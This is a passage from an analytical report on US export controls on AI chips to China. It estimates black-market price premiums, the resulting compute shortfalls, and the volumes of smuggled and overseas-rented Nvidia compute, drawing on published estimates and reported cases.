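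| | Price in China (yuan) | Price in China (dollars) | US price (dollars) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million | 0.59 million | 0.5 million | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | 7 million | 1.0 million | 0.55 million | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | over 8 million | 1.1 million | 0.4–0.55 million | 2.0–2.8 |
| Early December 2026 | 22 million | 3.0 million | 0.77–1.2 million | 2.5–3.9 |

These ratios are rough, and none allows for freight, tax or ordinary margins. The last ratio also depends on the exchange rate. At the rate Reuters used in April, 22 million yuan is $3.2 million, which would make the ratio 2.7 to 4.2.

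The US price is a bigger problem. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) recounts that in late November the Washington Post found quotes of $3 million to $3.4 million in Shenzhen, close to the SCMP's figure. The Post compared these with a US price of $500,000 to $600,000 and put the Chinese price at five to six times the US price. Its premium differed from the SCMP's by a factor of two because the newspapers used different US prices. The Post relied on an estimate by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, while the SCMP used third-party listings, which varied by more than half between hardware makers and may include different configurations. One invoice from each country for an identical machine would be better evidence of the premium than a dozen more quotes from Shenzhen.

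Older and weaker hardware also became more expensive. According to the June Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, servers with A100 chips, launched in 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that small companies use to run models, rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 in the first half of 2026. Few people would pay triple for a chip as old as the A100 if they could get a new one, so its price is good evidence that the shortage extended well beyond the B300.

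Rental rates, however, were lower in China than in the US until recently. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cites Financial Times reporting that in 2024 Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the US. By June 2026, a Financial Times survey found that Chinese rates matched or exceeded American ones.

Pan and colleagues report that renting a B300 server in China cost up to 190,000 yuan a month in April 2026 on a one-year contract, or about $4.76 per chip per hour. Outside China, an index from the trading start-up Liquid Compute put the rate at $4.55 in November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The contracts may not be comparable, but these rents show little sign of the 80% premium that buyers of whole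 servers were paying in April.

Server purchase prices and rents can differ because a purchase price depends on what people expect compute to be worth over the next few years, whereas rent mostly depends on what it's worth now. A buyer who expects smuggling routes to close will pay a lot for a server today, even if rents have hardly moved. Rents are therefore a better measure of how scarce compute is now, while purchase prices are more useful for learning what traders expect.

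### From a price gap to a quantity

A premium of 200% doesn't mean that a country has a third of the compute it wants. That depends on how strongly buyers respond to price, which economists measure by the elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is e, a 1% price increase reduces purchases by about e%. When e is the same at every price:

share of free demand that remains = (price inside ÷ price outside)^(−e)

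Free demand here is what buyers would take at the outside price. Three values of e give very different answers for the same premium:

| Price ratio | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (late 2025) | 91% | 83% | 69% |
| 2.5 (December 2026, low) | 63% | 40% | 16% |
| 4 (December 2026, high) | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 6 (Washington Post) | 41% | 17% | 3% |

An elasticity of 1 describes a company with a fixed budget for compute. When the price quadruples, it buys a quarter as much and spends the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, the company buys half as much, so its spending doubles. A company with an elasticity of 2 cuts its purchases sharply as the price rises, perhaps because it has an alternative or because its customers won't pay more.

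There is little evidence on which elasticity value fits Chinese AI developers. One Shenzhen dealer told the Washington Post that demand becomes very low beyond a certain price, according to The Insider's Russian-language summary. If so, demand becomes more elastic as the price rises. Pan and colleagues found that some companies had given up on buying B300 servers and were looking into renting, though others evidently still bought at 22 million yuan.

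Demand for any one chip model, such as the B300, responds more to price than demand for compute as a whole, because a company that can't afford a B300 may buy an A100 or rent compute instead. Applying an elasticity of 2 estimated from B300 sales to all compute would therefore make the shortage look far too large.

Trade economists have the same difficulty. *How Much Do Non-Tariff Measures Cost?* (Abbyad and Herman, 2017) surveys methods that work in the opposite direction, from lost trade to a tariff equivalent. These methods also need an elasticity, which researchers often take from other studies. Changing the elasticity changes the size of every estimate, but in the example the paper discusses, it doesn't change the ranking of countries. Similarly, the growing chip premium implies a larger shortfall in December than in April, whatever the elasticity was, as long as it stayed roughly constant.

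### Who collects the premium

Smugglers and dealers earn the quota rent on banned servers. It comes out of the price gap, which in December was about $1.8 million to $2.2 million per server. In July 2025, servers with eight B200s, a slightly earlier Blackwell chip, sold in China for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan. That was about 50% above the US price, enough for sellers to make more than $100,000 on each server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. One trader quoted in Hindustan Times claimed that people in the business had earned around $15 million a month in late 2026. With a gap of $2 million per server, that would take seven or eight servers a month.

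A crackdown can therefore make smuggling more profitable for those who stay in business. With an elasticity of 0.5, raising the price ratio from 1.5 to 4 reduces sales by 39%, but the total amount buyers pay above the hardware's outside cost more than triples. With an elasticity of 2, that total shrinks slightly because so many buyers leave the market.

Some of the gap compensates smugglers for risk. A smuggler who loses one server in five has to charge 25% over cost to break even, so a 25% premium could all be compensation for losses. At December's prices, a smuggler who paid the US list price could lose 60% to 74% of shipments and still recover the cost of the hardware. Smugglers also need compensation for the risk of prison, which is hard to price. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme.

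The payment for risk belongs in a measure of how much the cap restricts a Chinese lab, because the lab has to pay it, but not in an estimate of smugglers' profits. To separate the payment from the profits, an analyst would need seizure rates or the price that smugglers charge dealers for delivery.

The correction for the warranty depends on whether the dealer promises repairs, since Nvidia provides no service or support for smuggled servers. If the dealer does, the cost of repairs is part of the Chinese price, and the analyst should subtract it along with freight and tax. If nobody promises repairs, the Chinese buyer gets a worse product than the American buyer does, and the true premium is higher than it looks. Comparing quotes with and without a dealer's guarantee would show how much buyers value the guarantee.

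### When prices mislead

A black-market price is the price of the last chip bought, and most Chinese compute cost much less. Suppose the lab from the earlier example, which wanted 5,000 chips at $30,000 each, buys its 750 permitted chips at that price and 250 smuggled ones at $70,000. The premium on the last chip is 133%, but the lab has paid an average of $40,000 per chip, or 33% above the normal price. The lab's shadow price should be estimated from the price of the last chip, while the average shows how much of the lab's budget the cap has consumed. Calculating the average requires a record of how many chips the lab bought at each price.

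Different buyers also face different prices. Pan and colleagues report that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware directly on their books because they fear US sanctions. If the largest companies stay out of the black market, its price reflects what smaller or bolder firms will pay. The rents that Tencent or ByteDance pay abroad would better indicate how scarce compute is for them.

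Growing demand can raise prices just as a tighter cap does. If supply is fixed and demand doubles, the price doubles when demand elasticity is 1 and quadruples when it is 0.5, under the same rules. Demand did grow in 2026. Pan and colleagues cite a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese models' share of the world's token usage (a token is a short piece of text that a model processes) rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March. A fixed cap restricts more as demand grows, but the resulting rise in the premium is not evidence of better enforcement.

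The table uses the ratio of prices in the two markets to remove the effect of demand growth common to both. The rent for a B300 outside China rose by 70% in the year to October, so part of the increase in Chinese prices would probably have happened anyway. The ratio doesn't remove demand growth specific to China, so it has to be read alongside purchases. A rise in Chinese prices suggests stronger demand if purchases also rose, and reduced supply if they fell.

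The timing of price changes also helps identify their cause. Sources told Pan and colleagues that prices rose sharply after the grey market came under pressure, and linked the shortage to the March prosecution. This supports the view that reduced supply raised prices in the spring. But the 16 November rule on remote access can't explain most of the later rise. A B300 system had already sold for $2.8 million in China in October, according to the Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

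China's government has added to the scarcity. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the H20 after the US allowed its sale again in 2025. They did the same with the H200. The US approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May 2026 Nvidia had sold them none. According to BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, the first shipments came in August. Tencent and ByteDance each received 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what the US had allowed them, and could use them only in Hong Kong. Kasanmascheff's *Nvidia B300 Chip Exporters Have to Find New Buyers* reports that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China by 20 November.

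By the usual test for quotas, an allowance that is 90% unused is slack. In the first half of 2026, Beijing's refusal, rather than US limits, kept the approved companies from buying the H200. The refusal also affected the B300, because buyers who couldn't get H200s looked for alternatives. Pan and colleagues list the uncertainty over the H200 among the reasons for the B300's rising price, so American rules can't explain the whole premium on a B300.

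Separating the two governments' effects requires estimating what Chinese buyers would pay if the US lifted its controls and China kept its own. Brookings gives several reasons to expect Beijing to keep refusing American chips, including that Beijing wants a market for Chinese chips and, after the H20 episode, expects Washington to change the rules again. If Beijing does keep refusing them, some of the premium would remain even if the US repealed all its controls. The clearest evidence comes from chips that only one of the two governments blocks, such as the H200 in early 2026.

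A cap can also widen the price gap by lowering the price outside. After the November rule, sellers offered thousands of B300s that they had apparently bought for data centres with Chinese customers, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. Liquid Compute's index fell by 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The rule may not explain the whole drop, since the index had already been falling during October. Freedom Bunker cites a report from The Information of much larger declines, 30% to 40% on some multi-year rentals, but notes that other rental indices showed no fall. Prices appeared to weaken mainly in Southeast Asia and the resale market.

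If the cap has lowered the outside price by 7%, a measured ratio of 4 should be 3.7. If it has lowered the price by 35%, the ratio should be 2.6. For a single new rule, using the outside price from just before the announcement, adjusted for the existing trend, corrects this error.

That doesn't work for controls that have been in place since 2022, because no recent price is free of their influence. Linkins and Arce describe the same problem with textile quotas, which covered so much of the world's trade for so long that they distorted prices everywhere. If Chinese companies could buy B300s freely, they would compete with everyone else for a limited supply, and the world price would be higher than it is now. If it would be 20% higher, a measured ratio of 4 becomes 3.3, and with an elasticity of 1 the cap leaves China with 30% of what it would otherwise buy, rather than 25%.

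Low premiums are the hardest to interpret, because there is no premium when nobody wants to exceed the cap or when everybody can evade it. The US had banned the sale of B200 servers to China outright, but their premium there in July 2025 was only 50%, which could have suggested a mild restriction. Smuggled supply was plentiful at the time. A year and a half later, the premium was several times as large, although the ban on Blackwell chips was still in place.

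In 2024, A100s rented for 40% less in China than in America, which is even odder. Smuggling can bring the Chinese price down towards the outside price, but smugglers who buy chips at that price won't normally sell them for less. The low rents therefore suggest something besides leakage, such as lower running costs or data centres with too few customers. AI Frontiers cited reports of idle Chinese chips, which would fit the second explanation.

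The premium is equally low under a slack cap and a leaky one, but data on how much compute developers use, and where it comes from, can distinguish the two. Under a slack cap, developers use less compute than the limit allows and have no reason to pay smugglers or rent through intermediaries. Under a leaky cap, chips that are smuggled or rented through intermediaries supply a large share of the compute in use.

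## Counting the compute that gets past a cap

Telling a leaky cap from a slack one requires a count of the compute that got past the cap. The leakage rate puts that count in proportion:

leakage rate = leaked compute ÷ compute the cap was meant to remove

The lab in the earlier example wanted 5,000 chips, and the cap of 750 was meant to remove 4,250 of them. If the lab rents 2,000 chips abroad, the leakage rate is 2,000/4,250, or 47%.

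Many reports instead divide leaked compute by the lab's total compute. The lab holds 2,750 chips, so leaked chips make up 73% of its total. That percentage shows how much of its compute the lab would lose if the government closed the leak, but it is a poor guide to how well the cap works. If the government raised the cap to 2,000 chips and the lab kept renting 2,000, leaked chips would fall to 50% of the lab's total, but the leakage rate would rise to 67%, because the cap would then be meant to remove only 3,000 chips.

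Chinese developers get restricted American chips mainly through smuggling and overseas rental. Most rental was legal before November 2026, and the evidence on it differs from the evidence on smuggling, so the two need separate counts.

### Smuggled chips: counting from known cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling, counts the same chips at two points. One count is made abroad, where chips leave the legitimate supply chain, and the other is made among dealers inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass both points, so the two totals should be roughly equal.

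The count from abroad adds up allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The total is about 157,000 chips, or nearly 300,000 H100e, and two cases make up almost 90% of it. One is the alleged $2.5 billion Supermicro scheme, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 equal about 111,000 H100e.

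Nobody has established how many of these chips reached China. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of Supermicro servers went to China, although they say that most of the front company's orders went there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth was diverted. For Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, its assumptions range from none of the missing chips to all of them. It then discounts all the allegations by about 20% to account for reporting errors.

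The dollar value in a criminal case can be a poor measure of how many chips arrived. The Texas company Hao Global pleaded guilty to exporting, or attempting to export, at least $160 million in Nvidia chips, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips believed to have reached China, which would cost about $53 million at $30,000 each. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three people accused of ordering 750 servers for $170 million. A supplier's compliance checks stopped the sale, so those servers should not be counted.

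The biggest adjustment is for undiscovered smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of all smuggling, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% (a footnote puts the upper end at 60%). It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes their earlier shipments.

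Dividing the known smuggling by the detection rate gives the total. The last column of this table uses a known amount of about 153,000 H100e, after rough versions of Epoch AI's other corrections. That amount is 80% of the sum of three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro amount, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the smaller cases.

| Detection rate | Total implied by 300,000 H100e | Total after corrections |
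|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,200,000 | 610,000 |
| 80% | 375,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs. The median result was 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate gives almost the same range, so most of the uncertainty comes from that rate, which nobody has measured.

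Using a single detection rate for schemes of every size is also questionable. At 25%, three schemes as large as the Supermicro one would have stayed hidden for each one found. If investigators had instead found every scheme that large but only a tenth of the smaller ones, the corrected total would be about 370,000 H100e.

Smuggling cases also take a long time to become public. Gameblog's *Un PDG californien de la tech arrêté* (2026) reports that in October 2026 US authorities arrested a California server dealer accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, in shipments that began in 2023. One batch of 100 servers cost just over $22 million. At that price, the shipments would total around 1,400 servers, or 11,000 chips at eight per server. Epoch AI's table dates from April, so it doesn't include this case. A lawyer quoted by Gerut expects that investigations under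 way in 2026 won't lead to charges for several years, so a shortage of recent cases is weak evidence that smuggling has declined.

### Smuggled chips: counting from dealers in China

Epoch AI's other count multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 that year, and the New York Times found nearly 100. Annual sales per dealer range from about 200 to 12,000 chips. Middle values of 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each give about 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that dealers handle only about 82% of the trade, so its estimate for the whole trade is roughly 145,000.

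The evidence on sales is thin. The Wall Street Journal spoke to 25 dealers and the New York Times to 11. Many sold dozens of chips a month, while one described a single order of 2,000. The total for 2024 would be under 8,000 chips if both the number of dealers and sales per dealer were at the low end, and 1.8 million if both were at the high end.

For 2025, Epoch AI widens the range to between 20 and 200 dealers. It also allows for much larger dealers from April to July, when the US was blocking sales of the H20, because the Financial Times reported that a single dealer sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. The estimate based on counting dealers has a median of 700,000 H100e for both years combined, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

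Epoch AI then averages the two counts, giving more weight to the one based on cases. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range because an overestimate in one count can offset an underestimate in the other. The narrower range is reasonable if both methods are roughly right and their errors are independent. If only one method is right, and each is equally likely to be, the range is more like 200,000 to 2 million.

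The measured growth in smuggling depends heavily on the unit. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000. Smuggled compute tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), because about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the much faster Blackwell generation.

### How independent are the estimates?

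Two other estimates are well known. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), extrapolates from known cases to a median of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates the amount for 2025 and adds it to the CNAS figure.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% range |
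|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips | – | – | about 17,000 to 780,000 chips (2024 only) |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e (from CNAS) | 312,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million H100e |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e |

The totals from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI differ by less than a factor of 1.5, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the estimates share many inputs. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS estimate. Epoch AI took its 2024 range for the number of dealers, and most of its range for their sales, from CNAS. All three estimates rely on many of the same press investigations, so if dealers exaggerated their sales to reporters, all three would be too high.

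Epoch AI and ChinaTalk also both use the Supermicro indictment, which raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000. The main new evidence in Epoch AI's estimate is its database of cases, which depends heavily on the same indictment.

As a check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk instead estimated China's total compute from the work the country's AI systems do. The result, 2.8 million H100e, is close to ChinaTalk's count of chips, but it ranges from 1.9 million to 5.6 million depending on how many chips sit idle. That range is too wide to test an estimate of smuggling.

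Open records can show that smuggling happens, but they reveal very little of it. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutions over about six months. It also found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, or around half a per cent of the value of the alleged Supermicro scheme.

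### Mirror trade statistics

Customs records can provide evidence of smuggling even when no one is caught. When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysia should record an export and China an import. A large gap between these paired records, which economists call mirror trade statistics, can be a sign of smuggling. In an analysis from September 2026 listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

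If the $3.2 billion gap consisted entirely of AI servers, it would be a substantial part of the smuggling total. At Epoch AI's conversion rate for the Supermicro case (141,000 H100e for $2.5 billion), it would equal about 180,000 H100e. If Chinese importers declared resale prices of 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, it would equal only 90,000 to 120,000 H100e.

But the gap could arise without smuggling or recording errors. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going. Malaysia makes many servers, and TrendForce (2025) reports that Supermicro's new capacity in Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month. If a distributor in Singapore buys a Malaysian server and sells it to China, China may record an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records an export to Singapore.

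Goods passing through a country also make the count harder. Re-exports made up 19.4% of Malaysia's exports in 2024, according to DOSM's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics*, and countries differ in whether they count goods that only stop in a free-trade zone. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* explains that some chips cross borders for testing before they reach a customer. Customs offices may also classify the same machine differently, and a category for servers includes many without AI chips.

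Freight explains less of the gap. Import values usually include it and export values usually don't, but a 5% charge on $0.6 billion would account for only $30 million of the difference. Shipments that left in one year and arrived in the next also have little effect on a two-year total.

The recorded country of origin is the first explanation to test, because it could account for most of the gap. An analyst could check how many Malaysian servers went to Singapore and Hong Kong, and whether China recorded similar gaps before the US restricted AI chips. A gap that appeared only after the controls would be much better evidence of smuggling. The method can also miss smuggling, since a shipment that neither country records as a server creates no gap.

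Seizures can't settle the question either. The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reports that by October 2026 Malaysian customs had linked at least five cases to one suspected smuggling network. The seized chips were worth more than 100 million ringgit (roughly $25 million), less than 1% of the gap for the previous two years.

### Rented compute abroad

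Chinese companies may have gained more compute by renting it than by smuggling chips. Companies generally assumed that the 2023 controls did not cover renting, but BIS now maintains that they always did, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

Whether rented compute belongs in the leakage rate depends on the purpose. An estimate of China's loss of capability should include all of it, since a model trained on rented chips is just as good as one trained on owned chips. A measure of how well the US enforced its rules should leave out renting before November 2026, because customs officers and prosecutors had little to enforce before then.

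Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion agreement that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud company. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, that is 37,500 H100e, more than 20 times the number of chips in the Hao Global case. Many of the contracts in Southeast Asia run for five to seven years.

The total is much less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure starts from the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services leaves 16 million. Removing the compute that cloud companies set aside for leading American AI labs leaves 11 million, and sorting through the remaining buyers reduces that to 9 million. The lower figure is based on deals that journalists and companies have disclosed.

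The range is so wide because the lower end covers what Chinese companies reportedly rent, while the upper end covers everything that anyone could rent. Chinese use could reach 9 million H100e only if Chinese companies rented every available chip. King considers a number around 670,000 more likely, if the reports are accurate. That would be about 7% of the rentable compute, and each additional percentage point would add 90,000 H100e.

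ChinaTalk estimates about 1 million H100e (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). It adds up Chinese companies' known overseas projects, the largest being a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, and then allows for undiscovered ones. Like King's estimate, it draws on public reports, so its agreement with King's lower figure is only modest support for that figure. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say.

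Data-centre power capacity provides a rough check on King's figures. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that half (700 megawatts) could power 500,000 of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, which would raise the total in H100e, but some of the capacity probably runs ordinary computing or stands empty. So Malaysia alone could plausibly supply much of King's lower figure, but not millions of H100e.

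Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented compute for large training runs because of the delay in sending data between countries, but that delay matters little if all the chips for a run are at one site. Laws on moving Chinese users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

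Adding an estimate of smuggled chips to an estimate of rented compute could count the same processors twice. For example, Megaspeed's missing 50,000 processors are smuggled chips if they are in China, but rented compute if they are still in Malaysia and serve Chinese customers. Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters* reports that Reuters obtained records of $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts, some of them with an Alibaba subsidiary. The records don't show who finally used the compute.

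Estimating a leakage rate for China also requires guessing what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. If they would have bought 20% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide, that would be 4 million. ChinaTalk estimates that they legally bought about 460,000 H100e of foreign chips, so the controls were meant to block about 3.5 million. Dividing Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute by that figure gives a leakage rate of 19%. Including rented compute, which is between 670,000 and 1 million H100e, raises the rate to between 38% and 47%.

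If Chinese companies would have bought only 10% of world sales, smuggling alone gives a rate of 43%, and adding renting brings it to between 86% and 108%. A rate above 100% would mean that China got more American compute with the controls than it would have without them. That is hard to believe, so either Chinese demand was higher than 10% or the leakage estimates are too high.

### What enforcement has changed

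Tighter rules can increase smuggling by removing a legal alternative. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in about three months after the US blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025. Epoch AI attributes part of that year's growth in smuggling to the rule change. The limits on rented compute could have a similar effect, because a Chinese company that could legally rent Blackwell chips in Johor had less reason to pay a smuggler for them.

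Blocking a suspected buyer has not always kept hardware from reaching it. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal block list in June 2025. But the New York Times found shipping records of more than $800 million in Nvidia hardware reaching Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. The records don't establish where the hardware went next. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* reports that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance.

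The November 2026 rule appears to have reduced new shipments quickly. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause deliveries of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). A pause limits both the growth of rented capacity and the supply of chips that smugglers can divert, but it does not affect chips that have already arrived.

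Data on existing rentals will take longer, because data centres have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences for the Chinese customers they already serve. Until then, those customers may keep much of the compute they rent. Some of the rise in black-market prices in late 2026 may reflect demand from companies that expect to lose their rentals.

### Records that would narrow the ranges

Investigators could use serial numbers to measure the detection rate instead of assuming it. They would trace servers found in China back to their first buyers and calculate what share came from cases already known. Bloomberg has done this on a very small scale. It traced 22 servers in Shanghai to Aperia, a company already in Epoch AI's table, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. Aperia denies wrongdoing. Bloomberg also found a rack of 72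 Blackwell chips listed as collateral for a loan, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026). The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had originally delivered the rack to a Malaysian customer it did not name.

If 50 of 200 traced servers came from known cases, the detection rate would be 25%, give or take 6 percentage points. Dividing the corrected case total of 153,000 H100e by that rate would put smuggling between about 490,000 and 810,000 H100e. The range is 190,000 to 1.5 million when the rate could be anything from 10% to 80%. The sample would have to be representative, and reporters tend to look at sites connected to companies already under suspicion, which would make the detection rate look too high.

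A reliable inventory of Megaspeed's processors would also improve the estimate from cases. The company says it has hired a US law firm to conduct one, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. At a 25% detection rate, the estimate would fall from 610,000 H100e to about 430,000 if all the missing processors were found outside China, and rise to about 790,000 if all of them had gone to China.

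Regulators could avoid having to estimate the detection rate by checking a random sample of exported chips. CNAS recommends that owners outside the US periodically prove that their chips are not in China, and that companies notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. If BIS checked 1,000 randomly chosen servers out of 100,000 in a region and could not locate 50, it could estimate that about 5,000 were missing, give or take 1,400. It would still have to find out how many of those were in China.

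For rented compute, the most useful record would be how much capacity each data centre supplies to each customer. The November rule is a step towards this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters are expected to keep records of data centres' checks on who owns their customers, in addition to the monthly reports on chips sent to American companies in the five newly restricted countries. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. Ownership checks can identify the Chinese customers, but calculating how much compute they use also requires the number of chips and hours each one uses.

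## Switching to other hardware

A developer that can't smuggle or rent restricted chips can buy different ones. Its choice depends on which chip properties the cap limits, because sellers can still improve all the others. H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic speed, so counting chips this way can miss much of this substitution.

### How quotas change what people buy

In 1981 Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year. Japanese makers then shifted to larger and better-equipped models, and the average price of their cars rose from about $5,150 in 1980 to $8,050 in 1985. Robert Feenstra, whose simplified restrictiveness index was described earlier, attributed $1,650 of the $2,900 increase to better cars, $1,100 to higher prices for the same quality, and $150 to the general trend in small-car prices. Attributing the whole increase to scarcity would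 have overstated the quota's effect on price by a factor of 2.6.

The shift happened because every car used up one unit of the quota, whatever its quality. If the right to export a car is worth $1,000, a $5,000 car becomes 20% more expensive and a $10,000 car only 10% more expensive, so the better car becomes relatively cheaper. A percentage tariff raises both prices by the same percentage. The US imposed a 25% tariff on Japanese pickup trucks, and Feenstra found much less upgrading among them.

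The same reasoning applies to chips:

full cost of a chip = purchase price + (shadow price of one counted unit × units the chip uses up)

The shadow price here is net of the market price. If a cap allows the lab from the earlier example 750 chips of any kind, the lab will want the best ones. B300s, at about 2.5 H100e each, would give it 1,875 H100e instead of the 750 it would get from H100s. If the cap counts TPP, B300s don't give the lab this gain, and it does better with chips that have a lot of memory relative to their arithmetic speed.

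The US limits on each chip's performance push buyers towards larger numbers of weaker chips. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) examined the B30A, which Nvidia reportedly planned to sell in China with half the performance of a B300 at about half the price. A training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. Halving the permitted performance of each chip would therefore have raised Chinese labs' costs somewhat but barely reduced their AI capability, as long as they could buy enough chips.

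### Chips designed to fit under a limit

The October 2022 controls covered chips that combined high arithmetic speed with links to other chips of 600 gigabytes (GB) a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but reduced the link speed from 900 GB a second to 400. DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). An H800 counts as a full H100e, so a count in H100e would show no loss for a lab that switched to H800s one for one. The slower links would still put the lab at a disadvantage, because chips in a large training run spend part of their time exchanging data.

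In 2023 BIS replaced the test of link speed with one of performance density (TPP divided by chip area). A chip now needed a licence if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives its density as 2.9 and its peak rate as 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which multiplied by 8 gives a TPP of 2,368. The H20 was therefore just below the TPP threshold in the first case and the density threshold in the second.

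Nvidia also improved features that the new rule didn't limit. The H20 has more memory than a standard H100 and reads it faster, and Guru3D lists its chip-to-chip link at the full 900 GB a second.

### How many H100s is an H20 worth?

In 2025 Chinese technology companies had more than 1.3 million H20s on order, worth over $16 billion, according to the Institute for Progress. The size of that order in H100s depends on the measure:

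| Measure | H20 | H100 | H100s per H20 | H100s in the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 0.15 | 194,000 |
| Link speed | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1.0 | 1.3 million |
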